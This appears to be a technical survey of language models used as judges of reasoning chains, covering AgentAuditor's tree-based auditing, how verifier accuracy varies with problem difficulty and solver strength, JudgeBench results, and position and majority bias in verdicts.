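Some models judge poorly even when told to look for disagreements. The researchers collected pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain that had given Gemini 1.5 Pro trouble. They asked other models to find where the chains disagreed, trace the disagreement to its source, and decide which chain was right. GPT-4o chose correctly 43.2% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 84.5%. All these models are old now, and the gap suggests that current reasoning models would follow such a prompt much better than GPT-4o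 did.

### Merging chains into a tree

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* introduces AgentAuditor, a system that extends the idea to several chains at once. It merges the chains into a tree and asks the judge only about the places where the tree forks.

Suppose five solvers attempt the car problem. Three average the speeds. The other two work out that the trip takes 3 hours, but one of them then divides only 60 km by that time. Majority vote returns 45 km/h. The chains form this tree:

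```
Problem
|
+-- (30 + 60) / 2 = 45               45 km/h   3 chains
|
+-- 60 / 30 = 2 hours out                      2 chains
    |
    +-- 60 / 60 = 1 hour back, 3 hours in all
        |
        +-- 120 / 3 = 40             40 km/h   1 chain
        |
        +-- 60 / 3 = 20              20 km/h   1 chain
```

To build it, AgentAuditor first splits each chain into steps that ideally contain one calculation, fact or inference. It converts each step into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent the meaning of a text, and then adds the chains to the tree one at a time. At each position it compares the chain's next step with the steps that already follow there. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which for embeddings a and b is

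cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. If the similarity between a new step and its closest existing step reaches a threshold, the new step joins the existing one. Otherwise it starts a new branch. The researchers tuned the threshold between 0.5 and 1.

A divergence point is any point with two or more next steps. For each one, AgentAuditor gives the judge the original problem, the steps the branches share, and the next few steps of each branch, up to the following fork. The judge then picks a branch. The criteria in its prompt are correct facts and calculations, logical steps, respect for the problem's constraints, reasonable assumptions, and concise reasoning.

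At the first fork in the car tree, the branches share only the problem, and the judge has to choose between averaging the speeds and working out the times. If it chooses the times, the next packet includes the total of 3 hours as shared context, and the judge only has to decide which distance to divide by it. That second decision is much easier than assessing whole chains, but the first isn't, because choosing the right method is the main difficulty of the problem.

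A wrong choice at the first fork would permanently discard the correct chain. AgentAuditor can therefore keep several branches, a technique called beam search. If the remaining branches end in different answers, the judge compares them again or solves the problem itself and checks whether its answer matches one of theirs. If neither resolves the disagreement, the system returns the answer with the most support.

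### The gain over voting

In most of the tests, three solvers exchanged drafts over three rounds. All the models were Llama or Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main comparison covered GSM8K, MATH, AMC (another set of competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and tested four ways of organizing the exchange between solvers. On average, AgentAuditor scored 3.2 percentage points higher than majority vote. An ordinary judge that read the full chains scored about half a point lower than the vote.

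AgentAuditor also used fewer tokens than the ordinary judge, 973 per problem against 1,762, because it processed only parts of the chains. Its accuracy gain was smaller with stronger solvers. On GSM8K, the gain was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for which majority vote was already about 93% accurate.

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the tree from that of special training for AgentAuditor's judge, but a further test on two question-answering benchmarks does. The table gives accuracy in percent.

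| Method | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 29.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary judge | 30.5 | 58.5 |
| AgentAuditor without training | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| AgentAuditor with training | 34.2 | 63.4 |

The tree and the training each account for about half of AgentAuditor's lead over the ordinary judge. The researchers didn't give the ordinary judge comparable training, which might have narrowed the lead.

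### Deference to the majority

AgentAuditor's largest reported advantage is in minority-correct cases on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of these cases in which each method chose the right answer.

| Method | GSM8K | AMC | MuSiQue | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 6.7 | 72.7 | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| AgentAuditor with training | 65.35 | 81.8 | 64.8 | 47.7 |

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* attributes failures like the 6.7% to sycophancy, which here means tending to choose the branch with more support even when its reasoning is worse. Because the majority is usually right, a model can learn to treat support as a sign of correctness. This is reasonable, but a judge that only follows the majority can't improve on a majority vote.

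Deference to the majority can't be the whole explanation, though. When the majority on GSM8K was right, the ordinary judge still chose a wrong answer 10.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% for AgentAuditor. The ordinary judge was therefore at least as likely to reject a correct majority as to side with a correct minority, which suggests that it was also bad at telling good chains from bad ones.

The ordinary judge deferred to the majority much less in the other columns. On AMC it recovered most of the minority-correct cases. Its score equals 8 out of 11 and AgentAuditor's equals 9 out of 11, so the difference may be a single problem. On TriviaQA the ordinary judge recovered more cases than AgentAuditor did, but it scored lower overall because it overturned too many correct majorities. With only three solvers, some of these cases may be three-way splits, with no majority to defer to.

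More recent judges seem less affected by this pressure. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how many verdicts changed, beyond chance, when the prompt said that most people favoured the worse response. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15 in 100 did, compared with 1 to 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026. These were general judging tasks, however, and the same wrong argument repeated in several chains may sway a judge more than a single statement about popularity.

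Anti-Consensus Preference Optimization is a training method meant to reduce the judge's deference to the majority. The researchers collected problems on which some chains were right and others wrong, built the trees, and found the earliest fork that separated a right answer from a wrong one. Each training example pairs the branch that led to the right answer with a wrong branch. The majority is right in some examples and the minority in others, so the judge can't succeed by always siding with the majority. The researchers also varied the order of the branches.

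For a packet x with right branch w and wrong branch l, the training minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) ] )

Here π is the probability the judge gives to a choice, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how close the judge stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the judge moves probability from the branch labelled wrong to the one labelled right, and these labels depend only on final answers.

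Hiding the support counts from the judge would be a simpler precaution. AgentAuditor's prompt includes an instruction to ignore popularity, but then lists how many solvers support each branch and which answers they reached. Liu and colleagues withhold the vote and the final answers from their judge, although the steps they quote can still contain an answer.

### Where the tree can mislead

AgentAuditor has the judge rule only on forks, so the judge never rules on an error that every chain shares. If all five solvers had misread the return speed as 90 km/h, the tree would present that speed as agreed context. The judge would then have to choose between wrong answers, because the prompt has no option to reject all the branches. No chain had the correct answer in 83% of majority vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76% on TriviaQA.

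Merging steps is another weak point, because embeddings represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on matching texts that differed in numerical details. Their average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that many models give similar embeddings to numbers that share digits, even if their values are far apart. Negation can also have little effect on an embedding. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence still had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original after "not" was inserted.

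In the car tree, AgentAuditor might therefore merge "120 / 3 = 40" with "60 / 3 = 20" and hide the disagreement that matters. None of these studies tested AgentAuditor itself, so it is unclear how often this happens. Switching to language-model embeddings improved AgentAuditor's results slightly.

The opposite mistake is to separate chains that agree. AgentAuditor compares a step only with other steps that follow the same point in the tree, so a chain that works out the return leg before the outward leg would start a new branch, even though its reasoning is equivalent to chain B's. The judge then gives an unnecessary verdict and, if it prunes one of the branches, divides the support for the right answer.

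A strong language model could align the steps instead, but it may also miss differences. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 to rate how similar the reasoning was in 60 pairs of English and Chinese chains. Its ratings matched the human majority exactly only 42% of the time, though they were within one point 96% of the time. It never rated two chains as substantially different.

Each additional fork is also another chance to discard the correct chain. A judge that is right 90% of the time at each fork, with independent errors, would choose correctly at three forks in a row only 73% of the time (0.9³). Removing beam search lowered AgentAuditor's accuracy, which suggests that early wrong choices are a problem. Keeping more branches takes more model calls and leaves more of the decision to the final comparison.

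A packet may also end too soon to show an error. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a faulty step can look plausible when it appears and cause a visible contradiction only later. Its method checks whether each step follows from the ones before it and supports the next one. It then tries repairing the suspect steps to find which repair removes the inconsistency. On an arithmetic task with adjustable length, the method did slightly worse than forward-only checking on the shortest problems (98.4% against 99.4%) but clearly better on the longest (56.5% against 46.6%). AgentAuditor's judge sees only a few steps past each fork, so it could miss such delayed signs of an error.

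All the tests of AgentAuditor used small models, and results from related methods are mixed. Liu and colleagues took three chains per question from a 7- or 8-billion-parameter solver and had a 30-billion-parameter model check the conflicting claims. If the check refuted a step that the majority answer depended on, the solver wrote a new answer. This method beat a majority vote over the same chains by only 0.65 points for one solver and 0.41 for the other. On a subset of 160 questions, the full method got 118 right, a version without the graph of claims got 117, and majority vote got 116, which are differences too small to show that the graph helps.

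Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reasoning Diverges*, had more success with questions that require several linked facts. Copies of a model debated only the steps that led to their earliest conflict, then continued from the claim they settled on. With ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, this beat the best competing method by 1.3 to 6.5 points. But the copies could write new answers, so the gain doesn't come only from better choices between existing chains.

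Before the system accepted a settled claim, it checked that the claim still addressed the question and that its supporting quotations appeared in the source text. On questions where this check rejected at least one claim, accuracy was 56.0% with the check and 48.4% without it, which suggests that a debate can narrow to the right place and still reach the wrong conclusion.

A judge may not need a tree to beat majority vote. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), returning the candidate a judge ranked first was 5.2 points more accurate than voting over the same eight candidates. The ordinary judge in the AgentAuditor tests may therefore have done poorly more because it was small and untrained than because it read chains whole.

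### How well models locate errors

Researchers have tested more directly whether models can find the first mistake in a chain. These tests usually give the model a single chain, so they show how hard the task is without a conflicting chain but not how much one would help.

Wang and colleagues report results for models that read a whole chain and name its first faulty step, if any. People marked the errors in the GSM8K chains, while the researchers inserted the errors in the medical chains. The table gives the percentage of correct chains that each model recognized as correct, and then the percentage of faulty chains in which it found the first error.

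| Model | GSM8K: correct chains recognized | GSM8K: first error found | Medical: correct chains recognized | Medical: first error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.5 | 45.9 | 98.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.3 | 65.7 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3 | 68.6 | 95.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 33.3 | 44.9 |

Most of these models rarely flagged a correct chain as wrong, but they missed many errors, especially in medicine. DeepSeek-V3.2 found more errors, partly because it flagged more chains overall, including two-thirds of the correct medical ones. The two-way checks described above raised Qwen2.5 32B's rate of finding the first error from 45.9% to 68.1% on GSM8K, with little loss of accuracy on correct chains. In medicine, they raised it from 17.8% to 40.0%, but the share of correct chains the model recognized as correct fell from 98.7% to 71.1%.

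Finding the first error is harder than noticing that something is wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests judges on records of models using software tools to carry out tasks. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. A likely reason is that one early mistake makes many later steps wrong, and any of those can reveal the failure.

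Asking a model about each step by itself can be little better than guessing. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) tested whether the probability a model gives to a step being true separates first errors from correct steps. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was about 0.51 for all three models.

The format of a chain also affects how well a model can find the mistake in it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) told models that their answer was wrong and asked them to find the first mistake. Models that had written their chains as separate steps pointed to the first mistake or somewhere earlier in about 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% for models that had written ordinary continuous text. Three stronger models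 supplied the reference locations for the first mistakes, and all three agreed on only 51% of the step-by-step chains, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Those models then went back to just before the suspected mistake and tried again. They were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer if the steps they kept were free of errors. AgentAuditor splits chains into steps only after the solvers have written them. Having the solvers write in separate steps from the start would be easy, and might make both the merging and the judging more accurate.

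## What makes a verdict right or wrong: the problem, the solver and the judge

A judge's accuracy depends on the problem and the solver as well as on the judge. The same model can be useful on one solver's chains of reasoning and nearly useless on another's. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Variation in Verification* by varying the problem, the solver and the judge in turn.

The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both solver and verifier. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks. About half were mathematics, and the rest tested general knowledge or verbal reasoning. Every model wrote 64 chains per problem, and the study measured how easy a problem was by the share of correct chains, averaged across all the models. The verifiers then read eight of each solver's chains per problem, half of them correct where possible, and accepted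 or rejected each one without a reference answer.

All of these models are now old, and most did no extended reasoning. The researchers saw broadly the same effects of problem difficulty and solver strength when they tested reasoning models and the much larger Qwen3-235B, so the effects may well run in the same direction for current systems, though the exact percentages will probably differ.

### Hard problems, strong solvers and able judges

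The verifiers accepted more of the correct chains when the problem was easier. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that in these data the verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct chains on the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. The share of incorrect chains they accepted showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers reject correct chains on hard problems because they tend to work out their own answer, even without being told to, and compare the chain with it. On a hard problem that answer is often wrong, so a correct chain looks like a mistake. To check this, they had a model read the verifiers' explanations. It found a mistake in the verifier's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, which makes such mistakes a major cause but not the only one.

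The solver's strength affected the judge's verdicts mainly on incorrect chains. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the incorrect mathematics chains by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3 32B. Weak solvers often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong solver is more likely to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it. Chain A in the car problem is wrong in this second way, since its arithmetic is correct and only its choice of method is bad. A separate model that checked the chains for surface errors found fewer in those by stronger solvers.

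The comparison used only problems on which every solver had produced at least one incorrect chain, so the drop doesn't simply reflect strong solvers failing on harder problems. But faulty answer keys could exaggerate it. When the key is wrong, a correct chain is marked incorrect, and strong solvers write more of these chains. If a verifier rightly accepts one, that counts as a false acceptance.

For the verifier's own ability, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect chains:

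balanced accuracy = (true acceptance rate + 1 − false acceptance rate) / 2

Suppose a system has the verifier judge both chains of a mixed pair separately, picks the one the verifier accepts, and picks at random if both get the same verdict. Its chance of picking the correct chain equals the verifier's balanced accuracy. For Qwen2.5 72B judging Qwen3 32B's chains, that is at most 58.5%, even if it accepts every correct chain.

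Averaged over all problems, models that were better at solving were also better at verifying, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It looked different at each level of difficulty:

- On problems of middling difficulty, which the models solved 40 to 50% of the time on average, verification improved steadily with solving ability (a correlation above 0.9).
- On easy problems it improved gradually until a model could solve about 90% of them, and much faster after that.
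- On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, and on hard knowledge and verbal reasoning problems it didn't improve at all. On the hard verbal problems the verifiers did worse than chance.

A bigger judge is therefore not always worth its cost. When the solver was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o was little better as a filter than the small Qwen2.5 7B, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. Filtering helped weaker solvers more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B initially scored 10.3 points below Gemma 2 27B. Filtering both models' chains with GPT-4o narrowed the gap to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

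### What an acceptance is worth

How far to trust an accepted answer depends on the solver's accuracy as well as on the verifier's two rates. The rule is simple when written in odds:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (true acceptance rate / false acceptance rate)

The verifier in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct chains and 30% of incorrect ones. The ratio of these rates is 3, so an acceptance triples the odds that the answer is right. If the solver is right 40% of the time, the odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, so 67% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right 10% of the time, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, so 25% of the accepted answers are right.

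But the ratio changes with the problem and the solver. On a set as hard as the hardest quarter above, the verifier might accept only 51% of correct chains. If it still accepts 30% of incorrect ones, the ratio falls to 1.7, and 16% of the accepted answers are right instead of 25%. A strong solver also lowers the ratio, because the verifier accepts more of its incorrect chains. Qwen2.5 72B accepts 83% of the incorrect chains by Qwen3 32B, so even if it accepted every correct one, an acceptance would multiply the odds by only 1 / 0.83, or 1.2. That would raise an answer's chance of being right from 80% to 83%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives a ratio of up to 3.1, which could raise the chance from 40% to 68%.

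Ranking verifiers by accuracy is a poor way to tell which one will help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that accuracy alone didn't reliably predict how much a verifier improved a solver's results. A better predictor combined the solver's accuracy with the share of accepted chains that were correct. Verifiers were also more lenient towards solvers from their own model family.

### The lean towards acceptance

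Judges without a reference answer are often too ready to accept. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which models assessed feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At those rates, a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that the feedback is valid by about 1.3 at best.

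*SLMJury* (2026) reports that for the three best small judges in its tests, 60 to 65% of errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because that share depends on the mix of chains as well as on the judge. If most of the chains are wrong, a judge that is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong chains will still make most of its mistakes by accepting wrong ones.

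With an answer key, the judge mainly has to decide whether two answers match. It may wrongly accept far fewer answers than its disagreements with another checker suggest. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with a program that uses symbolic algebra to check whether an answer equals the reference. Of 997 responses to mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 accepted 127 that the program rejected and rejected one that the program accepted. One of the researchers then examined 40 of the 127 without seeing either verdict and could settle 34. In 24 of those, the program had failed to recognize a correct answer or the reference was defective. The other 10 were mistakes by GPT-5.5.

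Scaling up to all 127 disagreements puts the judge at fault in about a third of them, which is 4% of all responses, or roughly 5% of those that were actually wrong. This estimate rests on few cases. In eight of the judge's ten mistakes, the response stopped before reaching an answer, and GPT-5.5 gave it credit for the reasoning so far. A system that settles conflicts can avoid most of these mistakes by discarding chains without a final answer before judging.

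Less capable graders can be lenient even when they have an answer key. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey of 58 studies mostly concerns checking against a reference, cite a model that accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They also cite an exception, a trained scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Those incorrect responses were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot.

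The lean can also reverse when the task changes. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. The checkers from all 19 models, including top-ranked GPT-6 Astra, were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), judges grade legal research against a list of required points. The Claude and Gemini judges wrongly rejected points about three times as often as they wrongly accepted them, while GPT-5.4 made the two errors almost equally often.

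A plausible explanation is that these tasks change the default verdict. A judge reading a fluent chain accepts it unless it finds something wrong, whereas a response fails a checking program or a list of required points unless it meets every condition, including conditions that the checker's author got wrong.

When chains of reasoning conflict, leniency is most harmful in pointwise judging, where the verifier may accept both answers, 45 km/h and 40 km/h, and leave the conflict unresolved.

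### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

*JudgeBench* is a widely used test of whether a judge can pick the correct response from a pair. To build it, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer each question several times. They dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one for the rest. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. A second model checked the labels so that a correct answer in an unexpected format wouldn't count as wrong.

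They took both responses from the same solver for two reasons. A model that can't answer a question consistently should also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which makes the pairs hard to judge. Responses from one solver are also similar in style, so the judge can't use style as a clue, as it can in RewardBench, which pairs responses from different solvers.

Judges with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how well they choose among one solver's responses. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of the Skywork-Critic judge that were 4 points apart on RewardBench. Each judge picked one of ten responses by the same solver, and the study measured how much of the possible improvement over the solver's default response that choice achieved. Averaged over mathematics, programming and instruction following, the 70-billion-parameter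 judge achieved 18% of the possible improvement and the 8-billion-parameter judge 4%. Small judges didn't help strong solvers with mathematics or programming.

JudgeBench shows the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under this rule, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first. Tan and colleagues describe this as little better than random guessing, which is true if the guesser picks a chain at random and keeps the same choice in both orders. A judge that guessed separately for each order would score only 25%, and one that always chose the first response would score zero. The scoring rule also explains how some of the judges trained for the task could score far below 50%, the lowest being PandaLM at 13.1%.

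Reasoning models did much better even then. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4%, and o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high effort.

Tan and colleagues also had several models solve the questions. The table compares the models' accuracy (in percent) as solvers and as judges on the same questions.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Programming: solving | Programming: judging |
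|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Overall, the models judged about as well as they solved. They were better judges than solvers in mathematics, perhaps because a mistake in a derivation is visible on the page. In programming they were worse judges than solvers, even though they had two candidates to choose between. The mathematics and programming columns cover only 56 and 42 questions, so the differences between models in those columns are uncertain.

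### The scores of 2026

By the spring of 2026 the best models scored close to the maximum on this test. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges from nine providers on JudgeBench, RewardBench and MT-Bench. MT-Bench consists of chatbot responses on which human experts have stated a preference. The table shows seven of the judges, ranked among all 21 by Cohen's kappa.

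| Judge | JudgeBench agreement (%) | JudgeBench kappa | JudgeBench rank | MT-Bench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4 | 0.841 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6 | 0.875 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0 | 0.782 | 3 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.4 | 0.720 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 0.606 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 0.309 | 18 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 0.283 | 20 | 5 |

These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because Norman and colleagues counted one verdict per pair here, not two, and used a different prompt. On the same pairs, GPT-4o scored 66.7% by their method and at most 56.6% by Tan and colleagues' method.

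Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest agreement but Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest kappa, probably because the two measures treat ties differently. With two equally common correct verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, so Gemini's 96.4% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93, but the reported value is 0.841. The numbers fit if the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the judge called a tie, while kappa counts them as errors. On that reading, Gemini called about 5% of the pairs a tie and chose correctly in about 92% of all pairs, while Opus called about 2% a tie and chose correctly in about 94%. Every pair contains one correct response, so a tie always means that the judge failed to find it, and leaving ties out inflates the score of a judge that avoids the difficult pairs.

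Ties probably also explain much of the paper's main result, a gap of 34 to 41 points between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. The human experts often called a tie, and kappa includes those cases but the agreement figure doesn't. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but at 85% agreement that would give a kappa of about 0.78, and they report values near 0.48.

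To keep the judges comparable, the researchers turned reasoning off or limited it wherever they could. GPT-5.4 had no reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a budget of 128 tokens. Given how much reasoning helped the Qwen3 judges described earlier, GPT-5.4's low score of 81.2% is probably well below what it can do, and the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of the models at their best.

The ranks changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. One reason is that the benchmarks reward different things. MT-Bench measures whether a judge shares people's preferences, and a model can share them without being able to check a derivation. The other is that the MT-Bench scores are close together. All 21 kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, an average gap of less than 0.01 between neighbouring ranks, so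 a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.271 to 0.875. The JudgeBench order is more relevant to choosing between conflicting chains, although Gemini's lead over Opus in agreement there amounts to about three pairs.

JudgeBench scores for the frontier models released since then are hard to find. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tests fast judges that give a verdict without reasoning first. Four of them scored between 81.1% and 84.6% on the standard pairs, averaged over both orders. That is about as high as o3-mini's best score, though under a more lenient scoring rule. The paper also uses RewardBench 2, where the judge has to pick the best of four responses. The best fast judge scored 87.5%, compared with 88.5% for Claude Opus with thinking and 82.7% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, though the last two figures come from a sample of 300 questions.

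### Conflicts between strong solvers

A score of 95% on JudgeBench is good evidence that a judge can settle conflicts between GPT-4o's responses, but much weaker evidence that it can settle conflicts between today's strongest solvers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a 2026 model can probably solve most of the questions that GPT-4o found difficult, then pick the response that matches its own answer. When the solvers are as capable as the judge, a conflict usually means that the problem is hard for the judge too.

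JudgeBench contains a hint of this. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger solver than GPT-4o, and these pairs were harder for the other judges as well as for Claude. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, 53.9% against 56.6%. The fast judges of November 2026 show the same pattern, scoring 73.7% to 78.3% on the Claude pairs.

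The drop can be much larger. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of newer solvers' responses to programming tasks, with unit tests deciding which response is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on JudgeBench's programming pairs but scored 82% when choosing between two programs in CodeJudgeBench. Twelve judges averaged 79% on pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. These two sets contain different problems, because a solver that always gets a problem right produces no wrong response to pair with a correct one. Part of the gap therefore comes from harder problems rather than subtler mistakes. A system that uses a judge only when responses conflict also leaves out the problems its solver always gets right.

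Of these results, Gemini 2.5 Pro judging its own programs comes closest to a conflict between equals. It chose correctly in about 73% of these pairs, compared with 90% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 73% is well above chance, and higher than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on their own responses under JudgeBench's stricter scoring. So a capable reasoning model can settle some conflicts between its own responses, but its success rate is far below the 96% at the top of the JudgeBench table.

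Choosing among several chains is even harder. Jiang and colleagues also sampled five programs per problem and required the judge to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 82% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, and in 42% when Gemini had written them.

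## Position, length and style: what sways a verdict besides correctness

When a judge can't tell which of two chains is right, it usually still has to return a verdict, and features unrelated to correctness can then decide it, such as which chain comes first in the prompt, is longer or has neater formatting. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish this bias from ordinary error. In the car problem, a judge that prefers chain A because it treats averaging the speeds as valid has made an error, while one that prefers A because it came first is biased and would have preferred B in the other order. To separate bias from error, they add an irrelevant feature to a response and count only the verdicts that were right before the change.

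### Position bias and flip rate

Researchers measure the effect of order in two ways, both by showing the judge each pair of chains twice, once in each order. Position bias is the gap between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first chain shown. The flip rate, used in SAGE, is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

Let f₁ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first-shown chain both times, and f₂ the share in which it picks the second-shown chain both times. In all other pairs it sticks with one chain, which gives each place one verdict. If the judge never calls a tie, then

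flip rate = f₁ + f₂

position bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2

A low position bias doesn't show that a judge ignores the order within individual pairs, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. A judge with f₁ and f₂ both at 20% flips on 40% of pairs but has no position bias. A judge with f₁ at 40% and f₂ at zero has the same flip rate and a position bias of 0.20. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an example of such cancellation, since it has almost no position bias in the table below but flipped on 25% of the hard pairs in SAGE.

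The table gives position bias on MT-Bench for nine of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues audited.

| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

Small and cheap models did worst on the whole, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 also did worse than the older GPT-4o. Those two might do better with reasoning, which the audit suppressed.

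Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge. Its test–retest reliability on identical prompts was 0.992, where 1 means perfect agreement with itself, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. A judge that always picked the first chain would score 1 whichever chain was correct, so running a judge several times with the chains in the same order doesn't test whether order affects it.

The bias figures probably reflect something besides position bias. By the formulas above, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate. Llama 3.3 70B had a flip rate of 0.077 on MT-Bench, which would allow a bias of at most 0.039, but its reported bias is 0.057. The two measurements may cover different samples. Ties could also explain the discrepancy, because the audit defines bias by how often the first response wins. If a judge with no position preference called 10% of pairs a tie, the first response would win 45%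 of pairs, which would count as a bias of 0.05. Small differences in the table may therefore reflect how often a judge calls a tie.

Flip rates were generally higher on harder pairs. Across 16 judges, the median was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on the harder JudgeBench. The rate rose from 0.077 to 0.253 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.127 to 0.380 for GPT-4o-mini. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped about 40% less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. They were the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, so a likely explanation is that they could usually tell which response was correct, whereas many MT-Bench pairs are a matter of taste.

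### Why nearly identical texts flip so often

Position bias was much worse in a benchmark that Lech Mazur published in April 2026. Judges compared two lightly edited versions of the same short story, once in each order. Among the pairs where a judge picked a winner, the median model changed its choice in 45% when the order was reversed, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66% even at its high reasoning setting. On average, models chose the story shown first 63% of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale.

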